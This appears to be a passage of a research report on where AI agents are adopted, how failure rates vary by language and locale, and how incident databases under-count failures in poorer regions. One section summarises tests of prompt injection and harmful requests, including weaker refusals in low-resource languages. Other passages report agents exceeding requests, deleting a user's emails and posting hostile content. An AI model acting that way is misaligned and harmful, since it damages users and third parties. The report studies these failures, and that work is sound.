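Provider restrictions are easy to check, but usage figures for restricted places may miss some users. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China or the Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine. It also excludes virtual private network traffic from its country data, so a recorded zero doesn't prove that nobody in those places uses Claude.

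Distrust is a poor explanation for low use in poor countries. Several international surveys cited by Murugan and colleagues found that people in developing countries generally trust AI more and see more benefit in it than people in advanced economies. Trust may still affect use within a rich country, where the other obstacles are smaller.

### Who hands over whole tasks

Late adopters may also use agents differently. In its August 2025 data, Anthropic separated conversations in which people handed Claude a task to complete from those in which they worked with Claude on a task or used it to learn. People in countries with lower use per person handed over tasks more often.

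Part of that could come from the kinds of tasks people were doing. Coding made up over half of India's use, compared with about a third worldwide, and people hand over some kinds of task more often than others. To allow for this, Anthropic calculated the share of handovers that each country's mix of tasks would predict. Suppose 60% of a country's conversations are about coding and 40% about writing, and that people worldwide hand over 60% of coding tasks and 40% of writing tasks. The expected share is 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 40%, or 52%. If the real share is 60%, people there hand over eight points more than their mix of tasks predicts.

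After this correction, a country whose usage index was one point higher than its tasks would predict still had a share of handovers about three points lower. Anthropic found a relationship in the same direction in November 2025, when countries with heavier use also gave Claude shorter tasks and less freedom to make decisions. It found no significant relationship like this among US states.

Nobody has established what causes this difference. Anthropic suggests that culture or economic conditions may play a part, or that early adopters everywhere prefer to delegate tasks to AI. If early adopters are the reason, the difference should fade as more people in low-use countries take up AI. The work itself may also differ in ways that the task categories miss. In Anthropic's (2026) survey of about 9,700 Claude users, people in high-income countries gave lower estimates of the share of their work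 that AI could do alone than people elsewhere did, by about 10 percentage points.

Nearly all the evidence on differences between countries concerns a chatbot, and how people work depends partly on the product they use. In the same report, Anthropic found that producing a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in a typical chat, but a single request in a typical session with its coding agent, Claude Code. If most people in every region move to agents, they may all hand over whole tasks, and the difference between countries could shrink.

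Where a difference remains, it changes how a forecaster should compare regions. Suppose people give agents 100 million tasks a week in Region A and 30 million in Region B, and hand over 50% of them whole in A and 60% in B. A then leads by 3.3 to 1 in all tasks, but by only 2.8 to 1 in tasks handed over whole (50 million to 18 million). Regions with fewer users may therefore have somewhat more unsupervised work than their total use suggests.

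### Schoolwork, leisure and paid work

Daepp and Slaughter classified 686,722 conversations from 54,841 people in 227 countries and territories. They included at most 250 people from each country or territory, so that large ones would not dominate the sample, and excluded anyone with fewer than five conversations. Schoolwork was more common in poorer countries (rank correlation with GDP per head of −0.64) and leisure in richer ones (0.69).

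This differs from the early internet, where poorer and less educated users spent more of their time on entertainment. The finding about schoolwork looks reliable because Anthropic found the same pattern in another product a year later. Coursework made up 7% of Australia's Claude conversations in February 2026, while countries with low use per person had shares two to three times as high.

Daepp and Slaughter found more use for paid work in poorer countries, while Anthropic found more in richer ones. The Microsoft chatbot that Daepp and Slaughter studied was free, so workers in rich countries may have been using paid products instead.

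Students may be the first to adopt AI, in which case poorer countries look different because they are at an earlier stage of adoption. A forecaster could test this by following one country as its adoption rises. If schoolwork's share of AI use falls towards the level in richer countries, the stage of adoption is probably the cause, but if it stays high, the country's needs are probably different.

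The delegability index leaves these people out because it covers employment. In a country with little office work, the first sizeable group of agent users could be students who want an agent to research an essay or fill in a scholarship form. Their use would rise and fall with the school year, so a forecaster should compare the same months in different years.

### Intermediaries, messaging apps and Chinese models

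Some people will use agents through someone else. Suppose 10,000 farm advisers in Region B start using an agent to prepare advice, order seed and complete loan forms, and each adviser serves 500 farmers. B's adoption rate would rise by about 0.003 percentage points, too little for any survey to detect. But the agents would affect 5 million farmers, more than the 3 million people in B who use an agent themselves.

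Messaging apps could bring AI agents to people directly. A farmer who already sends voice messages could talk to an agent without installing a new app, reading or typing. Companies' figures may miss this kind of use. Microsoft's measure covers only 19 named services, so it probably doesn't count someone who talks to an assistant inside a messaging app or uses a model that a bank has built into its own app.

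Chinese open-weight models create a similar gap. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer cannot easily stop people in a particular country from using it. In its report on the second half of 2025, Microsoft estimated that use of DeepSeek, a free Chinese chatbot whose developer also publishes open-weight models, was two to four times higher in Africa than in other regions. Users of free models pay no subscription and avoid most provider restrictions, but the larger models need expensive computers, so most people will use them through a company that runs them.

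It helps to ask local software firms which models they build on before forecasting a long lag. If most name models that none of the usual measures cover, the apparent lag partly reflects missing data.

### Smallholder farmers in Mozambique

Agriculture provides 73% of jobs in Mozambique, where nearly every item on the checklist counts against early use. Most farm work is physical, incomes are low, and models handle many African languages poorly. The tasks an agent could do, such as comparing prices or applying for a loan, take up little of a smallholder's time and often involve people who deal in cash.

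There is perhaps a 90% chance that fewer than 2% of smallholders will report, in a representative survey at the end of 2028, that an agent carried out a task for them in the previous 28 days. This probability is high because the biggest obstacle is also the slowest to change. Indirect contact with agents, through intermediaries, is much harder to forecast. There might be a 50% chance that at least 5% of smallholders will be dealing with a lender, buyer or adviser that uses an agent to handle their case. Only those organisations could confirm this, since many farmers would not know an agent was involved.

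The first forecast would be wrong if a phone company or mobile-money service offered a voice agent that gained hundreds of thousands of active users among farmers within a year. That would also suggest that price, language and skills had been holding farmers back more than the nature of their work.

### Software workers in Indian cities

India's national figures are a poor guide to its programmers. Only 27.8% of Indian work is delegable, but the index rates every task of database designers and administrators as at least partly delegable. Software workers also have good internet connections, work largely in English and keep their files where an agent can reach them, and their employers can often pay for agents. Anthropic reports that people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, so this small group could account for a large part of India's total agent use.

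Suppose a 2027 survey asks professional programmers in large Indian cities and in the United States whether they used a coding agent in the past 28 days. There is perhaps an 80% chance that the Indian share will be at least four-fifths of the American share. A ratio below two-thirds would be strong evidence against this forecast. The most likely reasons would be price or foreign clients who forbid the use of agents on their code.

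How they use agents is less certain. India's low overall use suggests its programmers might hand over more whole tasks than Americans do, but coding agents encourage this everywhere. There is perhaps a 60% chance that the same survey finds a higher share of whole-task handovers in India than in the United States.

### Older people in rural America

Most rural Americans over 65 are retired, so a measure of delegable jobs barely applies to them. An agent could already help many of them renew prescriptions, compare insurance or dispute a bill. Price and language are minor obstacles for most. A lack of skills, trust and interest matters more, as it did for offline households that told the US government they had no need for the internet.

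There is perhaps a 70% chance that at the end of 2028 older Americans will use agents at less than half the rate of all American adults. This is the least certain of the adoption forecasts about people's own use, because it depends on a few companies. If a phone maker or a large bank turned on an agent by default, many older people could start using one without deciding to.

A rate above half the national figure would prove the forecast wrong. A sharp rise in use among older customers in the months after such a default would be an early warning, especially if most of them kept using the agent after first trying it.

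## Estimating whether agents fail more often where they are used less

Regions may differ in their harm rate as well as in their exposure. The harm rate has two parts:

harm rate = serious errors per task × share of those errors that nobody catches or reverses in time

Agents may make more errors in some languages, or when they work with unfamiliar local websites, laws and forms. Inexperienced users may give worse instructions and miss more mistakes. In some places, fewer people may be able to check what an agent did or undo it.

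### How much worse agents do in other languages

In *MAPS*, Hofman, Brokman and colleagues (2025) translated 805 agent tasks from English into 11 languages. On everyday tasks, such as finding facts on the web, success fell from 47.4% in English to an average of 35.8% in the other languages. Scores on mathematics and programming hardly changed, probably because most of the text in those tasks is equations or code. When the researchers translated the everyday requests back into English before the agent saw them, the average rose to 42%.

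Bad translation explains part of that gap. Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker (2026), in *GAIA-v2-LILT*, had linguists correct the everyday tasks in five languages. In one task, the translation software had turned the right answer, CUB (the Olympic code for Cuba), into the Arabic for "lion cub". The corrections raised success rates by 11 to 33 percentage points. The remaining gap ranged from 3 points for GPT-5.4 in German to 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 in Arabic.

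*OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues at Meta, 2026) tested seven agents in English and ten other languages on a simulated phone with apps such as email and a calendar. When one success in three attempts was enough, the agents scored 8.8 to 18.4 points lower outside English. For Claude 4.7 Opus, the gap was 9.1 points on that measure, 14.0 points on a single attempt, and 17.5 points when all three attempts had to succeed. The agent could still do most of the tasks in other languages, but less reliably, which matters because a user who sends one request gets one attempt. The researchers attributed about 55% of this model's gap to the agent, 35% to translation and 10% to grading, so its true single-attempt gap was probably nearer 8 points than 14.

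These failures differ in how much damage they could do. Outside English, the three agents that the researchers examined most closely spent more effort looking things up and less changing things, which may limit harm. But Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian often leave out the articles and plural endings that show how many things a user means, and some agents did more than the user had asked. For example, an agent told to delete "the invitation" might delete several.

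In *LoWAgent*, Monjur, Nisar and colleagues (2026) tested agents in four low-resource languages. They built six mock websites, including a railway booking site and a government portal, and changed only the language between versions. The table shows how often three of the models failed.

| Model | English | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 13.6% | 15.1% | 17.3% | 17.6% | 20.9% |
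| GPT-6 Luna | 16.4% | 25.3% | 27.6% | 32.0% | 31.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (open-weight) | 35.8% | 46.2% | 50.2% | 50.9% | 69.1% |

The choice of model can matter more than the language. GPT-OSS-20B failed more often in English than Gemini did in Amharic, so a region that relies on small free models could have a higher harm rate even if everyone there wrote in English. The researchers ran every model at its lowest reasoning setting, so users with normal settings would probably see fewer failures.

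*BabelArena* (Kuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models' success was 5.7 to 9.5 points lower in low-resource languages, such as Khmer and Tamil, than in high-resource ones. Misusing tools or getting stuck in loops accounted for a larger share of failures in Thai and Tamil than in English.

### Local websites, laws and forms

Most of these tests use tasks first written in English, so they miss problems that arise only locally. One task whose Korean translation Kim and colleagues corrected was about returning bottles on a road trip, and it still referred to American highways. An agent could answer it correctly without knowing anything about recycling in Korea. Translated tasks may therefore hide some of the regional gap, even though poor translation exaggerates it.

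The evidence from real websites is weak. In *GTA* (2026), the agent Browser Use completed none of its tasks on a German site and an Italian site, and 2.9% on a Japanese one, compared with 6.0% and 8.2% on two American health sites. Models usually handle German and Italian well, so the sites, rather than the languages, may have caused the failures. But the tasks differed between sites, and results from an agent that fails over 90% of the time in English are a poor guide to current products.

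Small features of a website can make agents fail much more often. When Monjur and colleagues added a cookie notice and a pop-up advertisement to their mock sites, Gemini's success rate fell from around 80% to below 20%, in English as well as in the other languages. Agents can also fail more often when their tools are described in a mix of languages. In *SEATauBench* (2026), average success fell from 68% with English descriptions to 55% with descriptions in five languages. A firm might have such a mix if its payment software came with English instructions and its tax software with Thai ones.

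There is even less evidence on laws and official forms, where errors may be harder to notice. If an agent fills in a tax return using another country's rules, the form may look fine until the tax office rejects it.

### Harmful requests and hidden instructions

Agents can also do harm because a user asks them to, or because someone else has planted instructions in a file or web page. AI safety institutes and other public bodies from nine members of an international network, including Singapore, Japan and Kenya, jointly tested agents for these harms. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two unnamed models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, covering fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

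The agents behaved safely in about 40% of English tasks, slightly more often than in the other languages overall. But only one of the two models did better in English, and there was no consistent pattern across the types of risk. For one model in one language, a score of 40% on 156 tasks has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so small differences mean little. Refusing a harmless request also counted as a failure, so a low score doesn't always mean that an agent did something dangerous.

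Other studies found clearer differences. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, report that models were more likely to start acting on harmful requests in languages other than English. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found fewer refusals in low-resource languages, even though the models' internal activity still differed between harmful and harmless requests. Nawal and colleagues also found that some responses seemed safe because the model had misunderstood the request or could not write a usable answer, so measured harm in those languages could rise as models become more capable.

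### Inexperienced users

Anthropic (2026) found that experienced users get better results from Claude, based on a million conversations from one week in February 2026. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that "experienced" meant at least six months of use. The Decoder reports an advantage of about four percentage points after controlling for the task, the model and the user's country. Claude judged success by reading the transcripts, so mistakes that came to light later probably didn't count. Early users may also have been more technical from the start, and people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude.

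An advantage of that size would barely affect a regional average. If the number of users doubles every year in Region B and grows by 25% a year in Region A, and nobody quits, then 29% of B's users and 11% of A's have less than six months' experience. If these newcomers' success rate is four points lower than that of other users, B's average would be less than one point below A's.

Inexperience may matter more when something goes wrong. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people use an agent for the first time. Each tried two tasks, such as planning a holiday or making slides, with one of two commercial agents, Operator or Manus. The researchers had chosen easy tasks, and people generally completed them, but 14 of the 31 ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent. Operator often froze without an error message, and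 many users did not realise that it had failed. Some blamed their computer or their own ignorance.

Most of these participants already used chatbots often, so people with less experience with AI might struggle more. The study had no group of experienced agent users, so it cannot show how quickly practice would help.

### Checking and reversing what an agent did

Indirect evidence suggests that human correction raises success rates considerably. The Decoder reports Anthropic's estimate that, when software sends the request, Claude succeeds on about 60% of tasks under an hour and about 45% of tasks over five hours. In the chat product, where people can correct Claude as it works, the estimated success rate stays above 50% until tasks reach about 19 hours. People may also use chat for different tasks, so correction may not explain the whole difference.

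Checking is harder if the agent stops using the user's language. In Kuang and colleagues' tests, 10% to 18% of runs in low-resource languages included text for the user in the wrong language. In a sample of such lapses across languages, the agents had nearly always switched to English.

There seem to be no direct comparisons between regions, so a forecaster has to ask about local conditions, such as whether a bank can recall a payment, how quickly it can do so, and whether the agent's developer answers complaints in the local language. The forecaster also has to ask whether the user has a second device, since Summer Yue needed a computer to stop her agent and many people in poorer countries own only a phone.

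### Reasons the regional difference may be small

Late adopters start with better agents than early adopters did. In *MAPS*, an agent running on OpenAI's o1 model completed 47.4% of the everyday tasks in English. In Kim and colleagues' corrected tests, a similar agent running on the later GPT-5.4 completed 60.0% in Hindi and 62.4% in Korean. The set-ups differed somewhat, but a Hindi speaker who started with the later model probably got better results than an English speaker had with the earlier one. But in any one week, people in both regions can use the same new versions, and the gap between languages still applies.

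Newer and larger models don't always narrow that gap. GPT-6 Luna's performance dropped more than the older GPT-5.6 Luna's in three of the four low-resource languages Monjur and colleagues tested. Among four sizes of Qwen 3.5, Caciolai and colleagues found a gap of about 8 points for the smallest and 13 for the largest. Training aimed at the problem is more promising. Monjur and colleagues trained two small models on 450 example tasks, and both improved by around five points, with larger gains in the low-resource languages than in English.

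The harm rate also depends on what people delegate. Schoolwork makes up a larger share of AI use in poorer countries, and a bad essay outline seldom does lasting damage. If half of Region B's tasks were harmless schoolwork and the rest had a harm rate of 3 in 10,000, the overall rate would be 1.5 in 10,000. But a mistaken $50 payment hurts someone who earns $200 a month far more than someone who earns $4,000.

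### Running a local test

A local test can replace much of this guesswork.

1. Ask local users which tasks they give to agents, and choose test tasks in the same proportions. If payments and deletions are rare but important, include extra ones and give each less weight in the final average.
2. Have local people write the requests in their own language. Decide what counts as success, an ordinary failure and a harmful failure before running anything.
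3. Run the tasks on the websites and apps that people there use, with accounts and money that belong to the testers.
4. Have two local reviewers judge each result separately. They should check what changed in the account as well as what the agent reported.
5. Publish the failure rate with its margin of error.

Human reviewers are worth the cost. In the joint government test, AI judges disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. The judges were usually too lenient, and disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An unrealistic copy of a service can also distort results. In the same test, agents kept using the real GitHub's search commands on a simulated version that did not support them.

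To find the cause of a difference, testers should change one thing at a time. Running the same tasks on the same local site in English and in Bengali isolates the effect of language. Suppose 200 tasks produce these results:

| | Succeeds in Bengali | Fails in Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| **Succeeds in English** | 150 | 20 |
| **Fails in English** | 8 | 22 |

The agent succeeds on 85% of the 200 tasks in English and 79% in Bengali. The 6-point gap comes from the 28 tasks with different outcomes, of which 20 succeeded only in English and 8 only in Bengali. The 95% range for the gap is about 1 to 11 points. If the testers ignored the fact that both sets of results came from the same tasks, the range would widen to between −2 and 14 points, and they could no longer rule out that language made no difference.

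### How many tasks a test needs

Rare failures require much larger tests. Suppose the true failure rates in two regions are p₁ and p₂. The number of tasks needed in each region is roughly

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The factor of 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. For failure rates of 1 in 100 and 3 in 100, the calculation is 7.85 × 0.039 / 0.0004, or about 765 tasks in each region. Testers would expect roughly 8 failures in one region and 23 in the other. At 15 minutes per task, reviewing both regions would take nearly 400 hours, or twice that if two people reviewed each task.

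With only 100 tasks in each region, there would be more than a one-in-five chance that the safer region had at least as many failures as the other.

Running 100 tasks eight times each gives less information about an agent's failure rate than running 800 different tasks, because an agent that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. Reviewers' mistakes can also distort the estimate. If they wrongly mark 2% of successful tasks as failures, a true failure rate of 1% will look like about 3%.

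Telling a rate of 1 in 10,000 from 3 in 10,000 would take about 78,000 tasks in each region, more than most testers can run. If a test finds no failures, the highest plausible failure rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3 divided by the number of tasks, so 300 tasks without a failure rule out only rates above 1%. It is more practical to estimate the error rate and the share of errors that end in harm separately, because errors are much more common than errors that end in harm.

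### Harm rates for Regions A and B

Suppose agents in Region A make a serious error in 10 of every 10,000 tasks, and people fail to catch or reverse a tenth of those errors in time. In Region B, suppose agents make serious errors 1.5 times as often, and people miss twice the share of them. The 1.5 figure is around the middle of the range in Monjur and colleagues' tests, where the three closed models failed 1.1 to 2.1 times as often in the other languages as in English. Using it assumes that serious errors rise in proportion to ordinary failures. The doubled share of missed errors is a guess.

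| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors per 10,000 tasks | 10 | 15 |
| Share not caught or reversed in time | 10% | 20% |
| Harmful failures per 10,000 tasks | 1 | 3 |
| Tasks per week | 100 million | 30 million |
| Harmful failures per week | 10,000 | 9,000 |

Two modest disadvantages multiply to make B's harm rate three times A's, so B has almost as many harmful failures as A with less than a third of the tasks. B would have more than A if its rate were above 3.3 in 10,000, and only 3,000 harmful failures a week if its rate were the same as A's.

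The estimate depends most on its least certain assumption, that people in B miss twice the share of errors that people in A miss. If people in B caught errors as often as people in A do, B would have 4,500 harmful failures a week. If they still missed twice the share but agents made no more errors in B than in A, B would have 6,000. Measuring how often people in B notice and reverse mistakes would therefore improve the estimate more than another language benchmark would.

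## Estimating where failures will be noticed

Regions A and B have almost the same number of harmful failures each week, 10,000 and 9,000, but developers and regulators will probably hear about many more of A's. The difference comes from the reporting probability, the chance that a harmful failure ends up in a record that developers or regulators can see. Nobody seems to have measured this probability for AI agents in any region, so a forecaster has to estimate it from the steps a report goes through.

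### Six stages from failure to database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harmful event and a public incident database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. Regions can differ at each of them.

Detection means that somebody notices the harm, even if too late to undo it. Many first-time users don't realise when an agent has failed, and they make up a larger share of users in regions where adoption is just starting. People affected by someone else's agent may have even less information. For example, a farmer whose lender uses an agent sees only that the loan fell through.

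Attribution means recognising that AI caused the failure. A payment that an agent sends to the wrong account looks much like an ordinary bank error, and people who have barely heard of agents are unlikely to suspect that one was involved.

Recording a failure requires evidence that survives, such as a chat history or a bank statement. Someone who shares a phone, deletes chats to free up storage or pays suppliers in cash may have no such evidence a week later.

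Most unrecorded failures may be missing because nobody disclosed them publicly. Summer Yue, who lost her emails, works in AI, and Scott Shambaugh, the target of an agent's hostile post, maintains well-known software. Both could explain what had happened, in English, to people who would understand. A shopkeeper in Region B who lost a week's stock money would need a journalist, a lawyer or a consumer group to take an interest. Organisations often have reasons to keep quiet, and few places legally require them to report failures. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, add that people who use AI at work or university without permission may hide it.

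Which failures a database records depends on where its reports come from, which is mostly the news, and on how it defines an incident. AIAAIC, a public collection of AI incidents and controversies, defines an incident as a "sudden" event, which excludes harm that builds up slowly.

Mengesha and colleagues give an example in which detection would fail at several stages. A credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country gives lower scores to everyone in certain postcodes. No single applicant can afford to sue, and no journalist reports it. The lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the problem.

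The percentages below are invented, but they show how modest losses multiply.

| Stage | Share passing in A | Left of 10,000 | Share passing in B | Left of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | 60% | 6,000 | 40% | 4,000 |
| Attributed to AI | 70% | 4,200 | 50% | 2,000 |
| Recorded | 60% | 2,520 | 40% | 800 |
| Disclosed | 10% | 252 | 6% | 48 |
| Captured by a database | 50% | 126 | 25% | 12 |
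| Within its scope | 80% | 101 | 80% | 10 |

No stage differs by more than a factor of two, but a failure in A is about ten times as likely to reach the database (1% compared with 0.1%).

Each percentage has to be a share of the failures that passed the stage before. Dramatic failures are easier to notice and more likely to make the news, so the failures that reach the disclosure stage are more newsworthy than average. A forecaster who multiplied by the share of all failures that journalists would cover would subtract some of the less dramatic failures twice.

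### What the incident databases contain

Volunteers supply the AI Incident Database, and 123 named contributors sent 84% of the 5,866 reports submitted by spring 2026. Most contributors told the editors that they send in articles they happen to read, though some search for cases and use translation software to cover other languages. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied 962 of the database's incidents and concluded that the reports come "almost exclusively" from English-language media. They warn that such data usually reflect how people report incidents more than what happens.

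*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) lists the database's most common sources as of May 2024. The Guardian came first with 143 reports, and the next seven were also British, American or international outlets publishing in English. The database had no field for the country where an incident happened.

The OECD's monitor is automated and much larger, with 9,218 incidents in 2026 compared with 1,460 in the AI Incident Database. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then pick out AI incidents and "hazards", which are events that could plausibly have led to harm. The monitor keeps somewhere between 10 and 30 of about 1,000 AI-related events a day (the OECD gives both 10 and 30).

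The monitor describes each event using three articles from different outlets, ranked by their standing in their own country. The OECD says this helps with fair geographical representation, but it doesn't help when no outlet covered an event. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and later ones are likely to appear as a separate event, so a story that runs for weeks in a country with many newspapers may be counted several times. The OECD acknowledges that the monitor probably holds only a subset of the world's incidents, and its description of the method doesn't list the languages covered.

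The clearest published counts by country come from AIAAIC. Agarwal and Nene found 905 incidents there in May 2024.

| Country | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 424 | 46.9% |
| United Kingdom | 59 | 6.5% |
| China | 53 | 5.9% |
| India | 21 | 2.3% |
| Canada | 18 | 2.0% |

Another 47 incidents had the label "Global" or "USA; Global". No African or Latin American country had enough incidents to make the list.

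The United States had 20 times as many recorded incidents as India with less than a quarter of the people, so its rate per person was about 85 times higher. Claude use per person was only 13 times higher in the United States, according to Anthropic's usage index. If that ratio held for AI in general, and AI were equally harmful per use in both countries, an American incident would be six or seven times as likely to be recorded as an Indian one.

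That is a rough guess. AIAAIC's count includes incidents involving self-driving cars and other systems largely unrelated to chatbots, and the usage data are from more than a year later. AIAAIC's country label can also refer to where a system came from, so an American product that harmed someone in India may count as an American incident. Still, the result suggests that a tenfold difference between Regions A and B is not extreme.

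Studies that use these databases have the same skew. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which examined 1,901 incidents, acknowledges that relying on media coverage gives too much weight to large, English-speaking companies. Combining databases doesn't solve the problem. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children, with 1,143 from the OECD, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database, but its sources were still mostly in English and it did not record the country of each incident. Even *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), which was designed to compare coverage of AI risks in six countries, used mainly English articles and left out Latin America.

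### Lessons from drug safety

Doctors and drug regulators have dealt with missing reports for much longer. The World Health Organization has pooled national reports of suspected side effects since 1968. Most side effects are never reported, even in rich countries. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%.

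Poorer countries report far fewer adverse drug reactions. *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Africa* (Ampadu et al., 2016) found that African countries had supplied 0.88% of the reports in the WHO's database by September 2015, when Africa had about 16% of the world's people. Its rate per person was roughly one-twentieth of the rate elsewhere. Part of the gap arose because most African countries joined the WHO programme late, with only two belonging in 1992. People in Africa also took fewer medicines, so the count does not separate low exposure from low reporting, and neither do counts of AI incidents.

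Reports from Africa grew as more countries set up national centres and joined the programme, which had 35 African members by 2015. But a centre receives reports only if people know about it and think reporting is worth their time. In a trial in northern Portugal, Figueiras and colleagues (2006) randomly assigned groups of doctors to outreach sessions on how and why to report side effects. Those doctors then reported about ten times as many side effects as the others, though their patients presumably had no more of them. The effect was largest in the first four months.

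A successful reporting campaign could therefore by itself produce a tenfold rise in recorded failures. But getting people to report agent failures may be harder than getting them to report reactions to medicines. A patient with a rash often sees a doctor, who can check the name on the packet. Someone whose agent ordered the wrong part has no equivalent of a doctor to consult, and may not know which company's model the agent runs on.

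Compulsory reporting also makes a large difference to how many failures are recorded. US road-safety regulators require companies to report certain crashes of self-driving cars, and Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,021 such reports for 2025. That one-year total, for one type of product in one country, is more than two-thirds of what the AI Incident Database had collected on all types of AI since it began.

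### How the record misleads

With a reporting probability of 1%, the 10,000 weekly failures in Region A produce 100 records, while the 9,000 in Region B, with a reporting probability of 0.1%, produce 9.

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful failures per week | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Recorded failures per week | 100 | 9 |
| Recorded failures per million tasks | 1 | 0.3 |
| Harmful failures per million tasks | 100 | 300 |

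Someone who read only the database would think that 92% of the harm happens in A, when the true share is 53%. Dividing the records by the number of tasks would mislead them more, because agents in B would appear to cause a third as much harm per task as agents in A, when they cause three times as much.

The database would also show changes years late. Suppose adoption in Region B doubles every year and nothing else changes. B would overtake Region A in harmful failures after about two months, at 1.1% adoption, but in recorded failures only after about three and a half years, at 11% adoption.

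If B's reporting probability were 0.01%, its 9,000 weekly failures would add an average of 0.9 records a week to the database, and about 40% of weeks would have no records.

Mengesha and colleagues give a real example of misleading incident counts. They studied how often chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when American users sought support. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold rise. Using surveys, traffic data and figures from OpenAI, they estimated that such responses rose only from 2.4 million to 4 million. They also estimated that conversations on the subject tripled from 4 million to 12 million, so the share with such a response fell from 60% to about a third. The estimates apply ChatGPT's figures to every chatbot, and the researchers gave only a 59% probability to their conclusion that use was growing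 while harm per use was falling.

Only six of the 12 entries for 2025 described what happened to an individual. Three reported on safety tests, and three were general stories about a type of harm. Six cases out of 4 million bad responses is a reporting probability of about 1.5 in a million. Most of those responses probably did no lasting damage, so this is not a fair estimate for serious harm. But it suggests that even the 0.1% assumed for Region B could be much too high for harms that people keep private.

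### Correcting the count

The correction itself is simple:

harmful failures = recorded failures ÷ reporting probability

If 0.1% of failures are reported, nine records in a week correspond to 9,000 failures. Chance alone makes this estimate uncertain, since nine records in one week are consistent with a long-run average of about 4 to 17 a week. A full year of data would reduce that error to about 9% either way, but would not improve the estimate of the reporting probability.

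To estimate the reporting probability, a forecaster needs a sample of failures found by some means other than reports. One approach for Region B is to split the six stages in half.

1. Recruit about 640 volunteers who agree to share their agents' logs for a year. At 10 tasks a week each, they would delegate about 333,000 tasks, which should include around 100 harmful failures. Reviewers look for these in the logs, then ask each volunteer whether they noticed the failure, blamed the agent and kept a record. Suppose the answer is yes to all three in 8 cases, or 8%.
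2. Ask banks and consumer groups for cases in which they have already confirmed that an agent caused the harm, and search the database for them. Suppose that 24 of 2,000 cases appear there, or 1.2%.
3. Multiply the two shares. 8% of 1.2% is 0.096%, so nine records imply about 9,400 harmful failures a week.

The 95% range is roughly 3,400 to 26,000, allowing for chance in all three counts. That is too wide to tell whether B has more failures than A, but it rules out what the database appears to show, that B has a tenth as many.

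Dividing nine records by 1.2% leaves out the first step and gives only 750 failures. That estimate is too low because the banks' cases have already been detected, attributed and recorded, so they are far more likely than the average failure to reach a database.

The two samples should also be representative. If banks see mainly large losses, the 1.2% will be too high for small ones. Volunteers who know their logs are being studied may check their agents' work more carefully than others do, which would raise the 8%.

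Comparing two databases is a cheaper but much less reliable way to estimate the total number of failures. Suppose one has 60 failures from Region B, another has 50, and 30 appear in both. The formula ecologists use to estimate animal populations by catching and releasing animals gives a total of 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. This assumes that appearing in one database makes a failure no more likely to appear in the other. But the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both depend on news, so a failure that no journalist covered will probably be missing from both, and the true total could be in the thousands.

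Trends within one region are safer to interpret than differences between regions. If region B's reporting probability stays constant, a doubling of its records means about twice as many harmful failures, even if nobody knows what that probability is. But the probability may well rise as people become familiar with agents and local journalists start to write about them. If it rose from 0.1% to 0.2%, B's weekly records would double from 9 to 18 even if the number of harmful failures stayed the same.

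News coverage does shift in this way. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* found that some types of risk were gaining share of coverage while others were losing it. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), an OECD presentation, reports that incidents were rising in number but remained a stable share of all AI-related events in the news. Much of the rise may therefore be due to growth in AI news overall. One check is whether mild cases are increasing faster than severe ones. Severe harm is harder to overlook, so an increase in mild cases alone suggests better reporting.

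### When to abstain

Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, or when experts can't agree on one. Their software also does not report a trend in harm if either period has fewer than three incidents that fully match the question.

Suppose we know only that Region B's reporting probability is between 0.01% and 1%. Nine records could then mean anything from 900 to 90,000 failures a week, a factor of 100. Chance variation in the nine records widens the factor to about 120, so the forecaster should abstain.

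The database records still set a minimum for the number of harmful failures in B, but they need to be checked for duplicates first. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 matching entries in the OECD's monitor for their 2025 question on self-harm, but only three separate individual cases after removing repeats and general stories.

The forecaster can also calculate the reporting probability at which the conclusion would change. If A's figure is right, B has more harmful failures than A whenever B's reporting probability is below 0.09%. People who disagree about which region has more harm can then argue about whether B's probability is that low, and a survey may be able to settle the question.

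### The UK test of July 2026

So far, the failures in this example come from ordinary use. Evaluators and developers find others by looking for them, and have found some of the most serious agent failures on record this way.

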